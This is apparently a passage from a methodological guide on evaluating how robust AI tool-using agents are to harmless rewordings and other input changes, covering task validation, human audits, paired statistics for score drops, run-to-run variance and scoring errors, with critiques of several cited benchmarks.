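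Paraphrases therefore need a judge that can understand them, and most suites use another language model. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5.4 rate the equivalence of 196 sampled pairs of original and altered text on a scale from 1 to 5. The pairs covered typos and three kinds of paraphrase. Average ratings for the four kinds of change ranged from 4.72 to 5.00, and no pair scored 2 or lower, but no people rated the pairs.

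The threshold is too lenient, because a 3 on their scale means that a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous. One pair with typos and three with paraphrased parameter descriptions received a 3, so 4 of the 196 pairs would fail a stricter threshold. In one of them, the description of an argument changed from "standard deviation" to "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that needs a standard deviation of 2 and follows the new description will enter 4. These flaws seem to have had little effect on the scores, since 17 of the 21 models lost one point or less when parameter descriptions were paraphrased. A likely reason is that the judge saw the descriptions of all the listed tools together, and a flawed description often belongs to a tool the task doesn't need.

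Two questions can have different answers even when the judge gives the pair a perfect 5. It gave a 5 to "What day is it today?" and "What is the date today?" because both require the same tool call, but on the fixed date of the Paris task, the first answer is Wednesday and the second is 7 October. The pair is fine in a suite that scores only the call, as theirs does, but not in one that scores the final answer, so the judge's instructions have to match what the suite scores.

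Model judges also disagree with one another. Zhang and Guo had a second model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, repeat 1,486 decisions that qwen2.5-7B had made. The two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random but at its usual rates. If both judges accept half of all cases, pₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.50 means they agree on 75 percent of cases. If both accept 90 percent, pₑ is 0.82, and the same kappa means they agree on 91 percent. The choice of judge could therefore decide a quarter of the verdicts or only about a tenth at the same kappa.

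Zhang and Guo don't state whether the repeated decisions were about whether two questions were equivalent or whether two answers matched. They probably included answers, because the recheck covers all five types of change, and only paraphrases and synonym swaps had gone through the equivalence judge. Either way, the choice of judge may affect the conclusions. The study's main result, that rewording changes answers more often than layout does, holds in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting format. With the second judge, it held in only 20 of 36, which is close to what chance would give. The recheck had about 41 decisions per combination, so noise could explain some of the difference.

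The choice of model to write the rewordings may also matter. In eight of the combinations, Zhang and Guo had three different models write them and compared the size of the effect. The effects measured with qwen2.5-3B's rewordings correlated at 0.79 with those from the larger qwen2.5-14B, but at only 0.34 with those from MiMo-v2.5-Pro. With eight data points, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to 0.8, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that the choice matters. In the main study, a 3B Qwen model wrote the rewordings and a 7B Qwen model approved them, and two models from one family may miss the same errors. A simple precaution is to have models from two developers write the rewordings, have a third developer's model judge them, and report the drop for each writer separately.

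### Checking that the task is still solvable

A change can leave the user's question intact but remove information the agent needs to answer it. The evidence-loss tasks in *ToolRobustBench*, which remove fields from the data that tools return, show how much this can distort a score. A mild version of the Paris task might drop the city from the record, and a severe one might drop the temperature.

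Models solved only 14.2 percent of these tasks on average, the lowest rate for any of the 14 kinds of change. To check whether the tasks were solvable, *ToolRobustBench* uses the human audit mentioned in the previous section and a count of the tasks that at least one of the seven models solved.

| Severity | Solved by at least one model | At least partly recoverable, according to a person |
|---|---|---|
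| Light | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Medium | 25 of 48 (52.1%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Heavy | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

If a model solves a task, that is good evidence that the task is solvable, apart from lucky guesses, but failure by all seven models doesn't show that it is unsolvable. The number of solved tasks also depends on which models took part. The models solved 49 of the 144 tasks, and 21 of those were solved only by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the total would have been 28 without it. Dropping every task that no model solved would be a mistake, because it would remove any tasks where the evidence was there and all the models missed it.

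The person's verdicts give a rough upper limit on what an agent could achieve. Averaged over the three levels, the person judged 68.3 percent of the tasks at least partly recoverable. Success on clean tasks was 97.9 percent, so even an agent that recovered everything the person could would have lost about 30 percentage points. The models lost about 84, so roughly a third of the loss comes from the test rather than the agents. That share is much larger at the heavy level.

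These estimates are rough, since seven out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15 to 59 percent. The real limit may be lower, because the audit's figures include partly recoverable answers. It may also be higher, because the agents, unlike the person, could use the original request, which might sometimes have supplied a missing detail. *ToolRobustBench* concludes that these failures don't come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. That is hard to accept for the heavy level, but fair for the light level, where every sampled task passed and the models still failed on more than half.

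Xu and colleagues check solvability before any agent runs. A separate language model, which took no part in writing the changes, receives the original task, the proposed edit and the scoring instructions, and answers four questions:

- Has only the declared input changed?
- Is the agent still being asked for the same thing, with the same expected answer?
- Does at least one path to that answer remain?
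- Does the task still run?

A candidate that fails on any question goes back for regeneration. The verifier may not repair it, which keeps writing and judging apart.

This is a good checklist, but not every item needs a language model. An ordinary file comparison can confirm that all the other inputs are identical byte for byte, and it does so faster than the verifier and without mistakes. One changed input can also contain several edits. In one published case, the altered notes from an earlier conversation name a directory that doesn't exist, a search tool that isn't available and the wrong tool for reading documents. Another change in the same notes causes the wrong final answer. The task still passes the check that only one input changed, but no one can tell from the score which edit did the harm. Xu and colleagues also don't report how many candidates the verifier rejected or how often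 a person agreed with it, so its accuracy is unknown.

Their verifier allows a task to leave out information if the agent can ask for it, but the note attached to such tasks requires the agent to ask. That requirement makes sense only if the information isn't available elsewhere. In the company-acquisition case, the figure was still in the slide deck. A fairer rule would accept the correct figure whether the agent asked for it or found it elsewhere, and count a failure only when the agent invents the figure or answers without it.

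### Running the task and storing the pair

The remaining technical check is to run the correct solution on the altered task. For the renamed tool, a script calls `wx_lookup` with the right arguments and confirms that the tool returns 17 and the scoring program gives full marks. A second script should submit a wrong answer and receive no marks. The first script catches a common fault, where the answer key still lists `get_weather` and every agent that uses the new name fails.

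The evaluator then stores the altered task beside its original, in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild it. For the renamed tool, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "seed_task": "paris_01",
  "fixed_date": "2026-10-07",
  "changed_input": "tool name",
  "before": "get_weather",
  "after": "wx_lookup",
  "made_by": "rename rule, version 2",
  "severity": "medium",
  "correct_call": {"name": "wx_lookup",
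                   "arguments": {"city": "Paris", "date": "2026-10-08", "unit": "celsius"}},
  "correct_answer": "17 °C",
  "checked_by": ["file comparison", "scripted solution", "human auditor 3"]
}
```

Researchers can easily lose track of which model wrote or judged the altered tasks. Zhou and colleagues say in their method description that gpt-4o-mini wrote the typos, but in their prompt appendix they name gpt-5-mini. They also name the judge as gpt-5.4 in one place and gpt-5 in another. Researchers should also keep rejected candidates, because the rejection rate shows how reliable the writing model is. Zhang and Guo apply five changes to each of 1,530 questions, which should give at most 7,650 accepted versions, but they report about 11,150. Readers therefore can't work out how many versions the judge rejected.

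### Acceptance checks and a human audit

An altered task should enter the suite only if it passes all of these checks:

1. The seed task's correct call returns the expected answer in the fixed environment.
2. A file comparison finds no difference between the two versions apart from the declared change and the matching update to the answer key.
3. All the protected words, names and numbers are still there.
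4. A judge from a different model family finds that the correct action is the same, and the final answer too if the suite scores it.
5. The scripted solution gets full marks on the altered task, and the scripted wrong answer gets none.
6. The severity comes from a written rule, and no model's results influenced it.

People should then audit a sample, because the model judge can repeat the same mistake across many tasks. The auditors probably shouldn't see the original task at first. An auditor who has read both Paris requests knows what the faulty one was supposed to mean and may read past the word "change". With only the altered task, the tools and the returned data, the auditor has to work out the answer and will notice that it takes two temperatures. The auditor should compare the result with the answer key only after working it out.

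Two people should independently audit each task and label it solvable, partly solvable, unsolvable or unclear. "Partly solvable" must count as a failure wherever the scoring rule demands a complete answer. Auditors need the "unclear" option and may use it often. When people checked the automatic scoring of 140 records for *ToolRobustBench*, they gave a clear verdict on whether the agent had succeeded in only 86. That sample deliberately included many heavy and failed cases, so the share of unclear verdicts would be lower in an ordinary sample.

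An evaluator who wants to detect a smaller drop needs to audit more tasks. If auditors find no faulty task in a random sample of n, they can be 95 percent confident that the true share of faulty tasks is below roughly 3/n, which is about 5 percent for a sample of 60 and 2 percent for a sample of 150. Suppose a model's score drops four points on paraphrased requests. If a sample of 60 has no faulty tasks, faulty tasks elsewhere in the set could still explain the whole drop. With a clean sample of 150, they could explain at most half of it. For a drop of 30 points, a sample of 60 is enough.

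The evaluator has to draw a separate sample for each kind of change and each severity, since the evidence-loss tasks would have looked acceptable if auditors had seen only the lightly altered ones. If the audit finds faults, the evaluator has to correct the rule or the prompt, regenerate the tasks with that kind of change and audit a new sample. Deleting the faulty tasks isn't enough, because the tasks outside the sample probably contain the same faults at the same rate.

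## Scoring the loss and its uncertainty

Once the suite has been checked, the evaluator runs the agent on every seed task and its altered version, which gives a pair of results for each task. The analysis should keep these pairs together throughout, because two overall percentages give the size of the drop but don't show how many tasks' results changed or how much of the drop could be chance.

### Four scores from one set of results

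Suppose an agent attempts 200 seed tasks and one harmless alteration of each. It solves 150 of the seed tasks and 130 of the altered ones.

| | Solved when altered | Failed when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved clean | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Failed clean | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Let n be the number of tasks, b the number solved only in the clean version (30), and c the number solved only in the altered version (10). The drop is the clean score minus the perturbed score:

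drop = (b − c) / n = 20 / 200 = 10 percentage points

The drop hides b and c themselves, since losing 20 tasks and gaining none would also give 10 points.

relative drop = drop / clean score = 10 / 75 = 13.3 percent

The relative drop divides the points lost by the clean score, which accounts for the fact that an agent with a clean score of 12 percent can't lose more than 12 points. But the result is unstable when the clean score is small. The relative drop can also make a weak agent look more robust than it is, because its few successes may be on the easiest tasks.

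inconsistency rate = altered tasks with a different answer from the seed task / n

This rate counts all 40 tasks in b and c, plus any task where the agent gave two different wrong answers. If there are 12 of those, the rate is 52 / 200, or 26 percent. The rate doesn't show whether the agent got better or worse, and 10 of the changes in this example were improvements. The evaluator also has to define "different" by the action or the fact reported, or a reworded correct reply will count as inconsistent.

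Success on all of k runs needs repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in s of m runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

success on all k runs = C(s, k) / C(m, k), averaged over tasks

C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from s. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, the estimate is C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 3 / 6, or 50 percent. Researchers write this score as pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which rises with k instead of falling.

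If an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each task in any one run, and runs are independent, it has only a 43 percent chance of completing a given task in all of eight runs. But the share of tasks completed in all eight runs doesn't distinguish tasks the agent can never do from tasks it sometimes fails. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, therefore recommends also reporting the share of tasks with mixed outcomes, since the agent has shown it can do these tasks.

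### The margin of error

To find the uncertainty of the drop, score each task as its clean result minus its altered result. In the example this gives +1 for 30 tasks, −1 for 10 and 0 for the other 160. The mean of these numbers is the drop, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(40 − 2) / 200 ≈ 3.1 points

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated drop, from about 4 to 16 points. If the evaluator treated the clean and altered runs as two unrelated samples, the margin would be ±8.9 points and the interval about 1 to 19. Pairing the runs by task narrows the interval because it removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. The evaluator can use the same method to compare an agent's drop with and without written reasoning, subtracting one drop from the other for each task.

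The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many tasks a suite needs. If results change on 20 percent of tasks and the drop is small, a margin of ±5 points requires about 310 tasks, and ±3 points requires about 850. When very few results change, the formula is unreliable and an exact binomial test is better. Under that test, even five losses and no gains give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

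Zhou and colleagues report a margin of error for every drop, which is rare among test suites, but they seem not to have accounted for the pairing. For o4-mini's 4.9-point loss on reworded text, they give ±7.1 points, which is what the formula for unrelated samples produces. A paired calculation on the same runs would probably give a narrower margin and might show that the loss is real.

Their margin for o4-mini's overall perturbed score, 50.2 ± 1.7 percent, is probably too narrow. It matches a calculation that treats all 3,522 altered tasks as independent, but these come from only 199 seed tasks, and the agent tends to pass or fail versions of the same seed task together. The usual remedy is to average the scores within each seed task and then calculate the standard error over seed tasks. Another remedy is to resample whole seed tasks with all their versions, as Xu and colleagues do in one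 of their analyses.

The clean and perturbed scores used to calculate a drop should also cover the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues subtract every perturbed score from the clean score on all 199 seed tasks. However, their distractor and metadata changes skip one source benchmark, which, judging by their totals, leaves out roughly 70 of those tasks. The drops for these two kinds of change are too large if the skipped tasks are easier than the rest, and too small if they are harder.

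### Why the clean tasks need a second run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can fail a task it has just solved even if nothing has changed. Lee measured how often this happens on Toolathlon, one of the two benchmarks Xu and colleagues used. In the published runs, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time, and 515 had mixed outcomes. Two identical runs would therefore disagree in about 15 percent of cases, and about 32 percent of tasks solved on one run would fail on the next.

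Random variation inflates the inconsistency rate. It widens the margin of error on the drop in success rate but doesn't bias the drop itself, because on average it moves as many tasks from failure to success as from success to failure.

Suppose the evaluator in the example reruns the 200 clean tasks, and the agent solves 148. It solved 14 tasks only in the first run and 12 only in the second, so the outcome changed on 26 tasks without any alteration, compared with 40 when the tasks were altered. Most of those 40 changes could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, although the net loss of 20 tasks after the alteration is much larger than the net loss of 2 in the rerun.

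Testing alterations only on tasks the agent solved in a clean run exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes were lucky. At the rate in Lee's data, an alteration with no effect would appear to make the agent fail almost a third of the tasks it had solved. An evaluator who selects tasks this way needs a separate clean run as the baseline.

The problem is probably smaller on short tasks. Toolathlon tasks take about 20 turns on average, and Lee argues that agents fail by drifting away from the tools that successful runs have in common. After an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart in their first half. This evidence is observational, and the drift could be partly a result of earlier trouble, since a run already in trouble may need unusual tools.

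Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, makes runs more repeatable. But even if an exact rerun gives the same answer every time, a trivial edit can still change a decision between options that were almost equally probable. It is better to run both the original and the edited input several times at the temperature used in deployment.

Scoring can vary between runs too. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran one agent 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, where a language-model judge writes new marking criteria for each run and applies them. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent and the judge varied, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. To separate the two, an evaluator can save the trajectories and have the judge score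 each one several times.

### Repeated runs, altered requests and faults together

*ReliabilityBench* combines repeated runs with altered requests and tool failures in one function, which it calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of the probability that all k runs succeed, with the request altered at level ε and tools failing at level λ

The perturbation level ε is the sum of the weights the designer assigns to the edits. At 0.1 the edits are synonyms, new date formats and reordered constraints, and at 0.2 the benchmark adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. At fault level λ = 0.2, 15 to 20 percent of tool calls go wrong. R(1, 0, 0) is the clean score, and the other values of R show how the score changes as each kind of stress increases.

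The experiment used 20 tasks, two models, two agent formats and k = 2. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9 percent at ε = 0 to 88.1 percent at ε = 0.2, and reportedly to 84.0 percent when faults were added. GPT-4o scored 88.8 percent at ε = 0.2 and cost 82 times as much as Gemini. Faults at λ = 0.2 lowered the success rate by 7.5 points for ReAct agents and by 10 points for Reflexion agents, which also write a critique of their own failures.

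Twenty tasks are too few to measure the surface well, though it is a good way to plan an evaluation. The fall of almost 9 points matches a drop from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs per level, or 14 extra failures. Each task contributed eight runs at each perturbation level, so two tasks could account for all 14. The finding that rate limits do more harm than a mixture of faults is based on two extra failures in 80 runs.

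The published surface is labeled as showing success on both of two runs, which is also doubtful. Each model has 40 pairs of runs at each point (20 tasks in two agent formats), so every value should be a multiple of 2.5 percent, but 96.9 and 84.0 are not. The claim that single-run success overestimates reliability by 20 to 40 percent is also weakly supported. The largest gap in the paper's breakdown by domain is between 87.5 percent on one run and 75 percent on both, an overestimate of 17 percent.

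*ReliabilityBench* also reports that performance falls more steeply with faults than with altered requests. This comparison means little because the designer chose both scales, and 0.1 on one need not be equivalent to 0.1 on the other. For the same reason, a table of R at each tested combination is more useful than the "surface volume" the benchmark calculates from those values.

### Ten models on 25 tasks per benchmark

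Xu and colleagues ran ten recent models once on each of their 50 clean tasks and once on each of the 12 altered versions of every task. APEX-Agents tasks allow partial credit, while Toolathlon tasks are pass or fail.

| Model | APEX-Agents: clean → altered | Drop (relative) | Toolathlon: clean → altered | Drop (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 4.9 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 | 4.3 (12.6%) |
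| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 12.8 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 | 3.7 (11.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 3.7 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 | 7.9 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 41.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 | 6.6 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 1.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 | 9.0 (28.1%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 9.6 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 | 7.6 (31.7%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 9.9 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 | 7.7 (48.1%) |
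| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 27.6 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 | 4.9 (40.8%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 19.7 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 | 8.9 (55.6%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 22.7 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 | 5.3 (22.1%) |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 15.3 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 | 6.6 (26.4%) |

The average loss in points is more than twice as large on APEX-Agents as on Toolathlon, but the relative loss is larger on Toolathlon. The mean score falls by 21.8 percent on APEX-Agents and 26.4 percent on Toolathlon. Averaging the ten models' own relative drops instead gives 21.6 and 29.9 percent, because this method gives more weight to models with low clean scores.

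These averages measure more than robustness to harmless changes, because some of the 12 versions have missing information. For the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, removing information from the user's request reduced performance on Toolathlon far more than any other change did. The 26.4 percent figure therefore partly measures whether agents ask for missing information.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents but came seventh on the altered tasks. The models' order by relative drop differed between benchmarks. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents but was sixth on Toolathlon, and the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.05.

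Can 25 tasks support these comparisons? On Toolathlon, one task is worth 4 points of the clean score. GLM-5.2 solved four clean tasks, which gives its relative drop of 55.6 percent. With one success fewer, the relative drop would have been 41 percent, and with one more, 64 percent. (GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 isn't possible at all for 25 pass-or-fail tasks attempted once, so the paper must have omitted something about how it scored that model.)

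Lee's data allow a rougher but more general check. If two identical runs disagree 15 percent of the time, the random variance of one run is about 0.075 per task. The standard deviation of a clean score on 25 tasks is then √(0.075 / 25), or 5.5 points. The altered score varies much less because it averages 300 runs. A single model's drop would have to exceed about 11 points to stand out, and none of the Toolathlon drops is that large. Lee's models are older and may be more erratic than these ten, but the threshold would have to be much lower to change the conclusion for most of them.

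The overall finding is much firmer. If the changes had no effect, all ten models would score lower on Toolathlon only about one time in a thousand. Averaging over ten models reduces the random variation to about ±3.5 points, well below the average loss of 6.6. That margin applies only to these 25 tasks, which weren't a random sample, and the loss might differ on other tasks.

Some results for single models on APEX-Agents are also convincing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41 points, and its margin of error is about ±23 points even on pessimistic assumptions. The losses of 1 to 5 points for Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol are too small to rank these models against one another. The near-zero correlation between benchmarks is also weak evidence that robustness on one fails to carry over to another, because this much noise in the individual drops would change the models' order even if robustness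 did carry over.

Xu and colleagues also compared robustness with general capability, measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a published composite of benchmark scores. More capable models tended to lose less, with rank correlations of roughly 0.3 and 0.4 on the two benchmarks, but neither correlation was statistically significant. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate link. The index scores were the best published for each model family and did not always match the configuration tested. The clearest exception is the pair of DeepSeek models, which differ by one point on the index but by 37 points in their APEX-Agents drops. That difference is reason enough to test candidate models directly before choosing one.

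Success rates don't measure how many tokens an agent uses to recover from a change. For Hunyuan-3-High, the mean number of tokens in a successful run rose by 73 percent on altered tasks, and the number of successes per million tokens fell by 44 percent. The median for successful runs barely changed, since most used about as many tokens as before, but a few got stuck in long loops and raised the mean.

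Mean token use determines the bill, but it is hard to estimate when it depends on a few runs. In the related analysis of run lengths, altering the carried-over context roughly doubled input tokens on average, with a mean ratio of about 2 and a standard deviation near 6 over 72 pairs. The margin on that ratio is about ±1.4, so the true ratio could be 1, meaning no change. It makes sense to report the median and a high percentile as well, and to limit the number of turns in deployment.

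### When the scoring program is wrong

All these calculations assume that the scoring program marks correct results as correct. Exact matching, which compares the agent's arguments with a list of accepted values, often marks correct results as wrong when the request has changed.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, reworded 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of tool calls. One rewording changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL" in a request about humidity. Agents entered "Miami, FL" as the location. The answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and even "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so the scoring program marked the call wrong.

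The nine models' scores fell by 8 to 19 percent in relative terms. Between 70 and 90 percent of the errors were mismatched argument values, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to the scoring. This could explain the whole drop. Llama 3.1 70B failed 3.5 percent of the original tasks and 17.5 percent of the reworded ones. If all the mismatched values were correct, its error rate on the reworded tasks would be between 2 and 5 percent, about the same as before. That range is a lower bound, because some mismatches were surely real mistakes and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor didn't rescore them.

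People write answer keys with the original wording in mind, so the keys tend to mark correct answers wrong mainly on the altered tasks. This makes the measured drop in performance too large. Adding more tasks narrows the interval around that estimate but doesn't correct the error.

One remedy is to convert both values to a standard form before comparing them, as the scorer in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) does. This is repeatable and works well for dates, capital letters and units, but someone has to anticipate each variation. A language model can judge the rest. *PluginEval* (2026) gives its judge the user's request and a human-verified correct call, and forbids it from adding its own requirements. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, instructs its judge to treat "August 20" and "2026-08-20" as equal. It also accepts numbers within 5 percent, which may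 be fine for a rough search filter but would let an agent refund $104 instead of $100.

Comparing the final state of a database avoids many disputes over wording, but it has its own errors. In one case from the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the request to a human without making the returns. The agent passed because the answer key required an unchanged database. In another case, an agent correctly gave the cost of a user's remaining flights as 708 dollars but failed because the answer key still included flights the user was cancelling.

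In the audit, official verdicts disagreed with expert reviewers on 92 of 496 tasks across four benchmarks, including 40 of 200 on BFCL. The paper also introduces a competing benchmark, and two of its four authors work at the company CoreThink AI, which gives them a commercial interest in the result. *Forethought* (2026) describes what may be the same review, also by three annotators over about 89 hours, and states that it does not claim the annotators were independent of the system's development. Given these concerns, the individual cases are easier to trust than the overall rate.

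*Forethought* offers a sensible rule for correcting verdicts. The rule overturns a failure only if the agent reached the same state by another valid route, lost marks only for formatting, or did setup that the reference solution left out. An unrequested action with real side effects still counts as an error. Reviewers should apply such a rule to both clean and altered runs, without knowing which is which. If they check only the failures on altered tasks, the drop in performance will look smaller whether or not the agent is actually more robust.

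### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a robustness result:

1. The number of seed tasks, altered versions per task and runs per version, with the model version, temperature and reasoning setting.
2. The clean and perturbed scores on the same tasks, and how many tasks the agent solved only clean and only altered.
3. The drop in points with a 95 percent interval calculated over seed tasks, and the relative drop beside it.
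4. The same figures for a rerun of the unaltered tasks, including the inconsistency rate.
5. Success on all of k runs, with the value of k, and the share of tasks with mixed outcomes.
6. Results for each kind of change and each severity, with only harmless changes in the headline figure.
7. The mean, the median and a high percentile of tokens per run, and the number of successes per million tokens.
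8. The scoring rule, the equivalent answers it accepts, and how often it disagreed with people who checked a sample of clean and altered runs.
9. The number of runs that crashed or timed out, and whether they counted as failures.
10. A file with the result of every run, so that others can recalculate the intervals.

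## Why rewording a request changes what the agent does

An agent picks its tool and arguments by predicting a likely continuation of its prompt, so two requests with the same meaning can lead to different calls. The new wording may leave out a cue for the right tool, or the agent may copy a word into an argument where it doesn't belong or treat an irrelevant remark as part of the task. On longer tasks, a slight difference in an early step can also lead to a different result. An evaluator who measures a drop on reworded requests therefore still has to find out what went wrong in those runs.

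### From the request to the wrong call

Suppose the weather agent has a second tool, `get_climate`, which returns the average temperature for any date of the year. The original request mentions "tomorrow", which calls for a forecast. Since today is 7 October, "How warm will Paris be on 8 October, in Celsius?" asks for the same thing, but it lacks the best cue for choosing the forecast tool. The agent may now call `get_climate` and report an average. The bug report about "summarise the document" describes a real case, in which the model chose a search tool.

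In *ToolRobustBench*, 89.9 percent of failures on altered requests come from choosing the wrong tool. This mistake can be hard to spot because the agent goes on to fill in the wrong tool's arguments, and the visible error may be in one of them. The benchmark's scoring program therefore traces each failure back to its earliest faulty step. In 10.8 percent of failures on altered requests, that step came before the visible error. Correcting the step the program identified would have turned 81 percent of the sampled failures that began with an altered request into successes.

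Agents also make a different kind of error when they copy a user's wording into a tool call. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for the top search queries related to Bitcoin "worldwide". The agent enters `region="world"`, which the tool doesn't support, then tries "COUNTRY" and "US" before giving up. Another user wants the first 3 results of a literature search, and the agent enters `id_list="0,1,2,3"`. Neither request looks altered, so these cases show how the error happens but not how often rewording causes it. Rewording can easily cause it, though, by replacing a value the tool accepts with a phrase it doesn't.

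The agent can also take a value from an irrelevant remark. If the user adds "My flight from Rome lands at nine" to the Paris request, the agent might look up the weather in Rome, or ask for the temperature at nine o'clock. Such remarks seem to do more harm when they look relevant. *ToolRobustBench* adds either a secondary goal or material close in meaning to the task, and this kind of distraction was the most harmful of its four kinds of request change. Zhang and Guo insert a plainly irrelevant sentence, and they find distractors and layout changes less harmful than rewording. An evaluator who tests only obvious distractors will probably underestimate how much harm distractors can do.

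On a task with several calls, one wrong value can spoil every later step. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a user who wants search suggestions for Australia and details of the first one. The agent enters "US" as the region, so the call works but returns suggestions for the wrong country. The agent then passes a wrong identifier to the next call, which fails, and it abandons the task.

### Which arguments go wrong

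To find out how arguments fail, three annotators on Xiong and colleagues' team read runs of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, and sorted the errors into five kinds:

- Missing information: the agent leaves out an argument that the task needs.
- Redundant information: it adds a restriction that the user didn't ask for.
- Hallucinated name: it uses an argument name that the tool doesn't have.
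- Task deviation: it enters a value that doesn't fit the task, such as the wrong region or date.
- Specification mismatch: it enters a value whose type, range or format the tool doesn't accept.

They then took 600 runs for each of four models and applied 15 changes: six to the tool documentation, five to the returned data and four to the user's request. Two of the request changes delete the first or last value the tool needs, a third replaces values with complicated descriptions, and the fourth adds text that resembles the values. Task deviation was by far the most common result. The table gives its rate in percent, with a change to the returned data in the top row for comparison.

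| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned field names put in camel case | 19.0 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Similar but irrelevant text added to the request | 20.7 | 19.5 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| Values in the request replaced by descriptions | 27.3 | 28.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| First value deleted from the request | 58.2 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 55.2 |
| Last value deleted from the request | 58.8 | 50.5 | 44.3 | 55.2 |

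The study has no results for a rerun of the unaltered tasks, so these rates don't show how much each change added. The top row is a rough substitute, because writing `airQuality` instead of `air_quality` in a returned record should hardly affect what the agent enters. The 19 or 20 percent for the two GPT models is therefore probably mostly variation between runs. Compared with that row, added text made no clear difference to the GPT models' results and worsened the other two models' results by 3 to 5 points. Replacing values with descriptions worsened results by 8 to 16 points.

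The much higher rates in the last two rows show that these models often made up a missing value instead of asking for it. They don't measure sensitivity to wording, because deleting a value usually removes information the agent needs. Some deletions do no harm, such as removing "ja" from "Japanese language (ja)", and some agents called another tool to look up what was missing.

Most of the wrong calls ran without an error message. When requests described values instead of stating them, GPT-4o-mini entered a wrong value in 28.2 percent of cases, yet 99.3 percent of its calls ran without an error. An operator who monitors only failed calls would miss almost all of these mistakes. Hallucinated names, which do make calls fail, stayed below 4 percent under all 15 changes, and Xiong and colleagues attribute them to the models' training rather than to the inputs.

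More than half of the failed runs had more than one kind of error. After an agent added a restriction nobody asked for, 72 percent of the errors linked to that restriction were task deviations. The study's interpretation is that one failure led to another, which is plausible, since a restricted search returns different results for the next step to use. But task deviation was the most common error under nearly every change, so it would often follow other errors even if they didn't cause it. The four models are also old now, and the rates may be lower for current ones.

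Most of the errors in Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's study were also mismatched argument values, though many of these were due to problems with the answer key. In *ToolRobustBench*, by contrast, the most common error is choosing the wrong tool. The number of similar tools probably explains much of the difference. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor took their tasks from BFCL, and the BFCL tasks in Zhou and colleagues' sample offer only 2.8 tools on average. With so few tools, an agent is unlikely to choose the wrong one, so most of the possible errors are in the arguments. *ToolRobustBench* uses 16 tools, some of which are similar, such as one for routes and one for travel times. Its heavier changes also add competing goals, which can suggest a different tool.

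### Rewording compared with layout

Zhang and Guo ran the largest comparison of different kinds of edit. They tested ten models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to commercial systems such as Gemini-2.5-Flash, on three benchmarks: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents). Each model answered in two formats, chain-of-thought and ReAct, giving 60 configurations. They added eight more by varying the model that writes the rewordings, for a total of 68. Each configuration has between 20 and 50 original questions.

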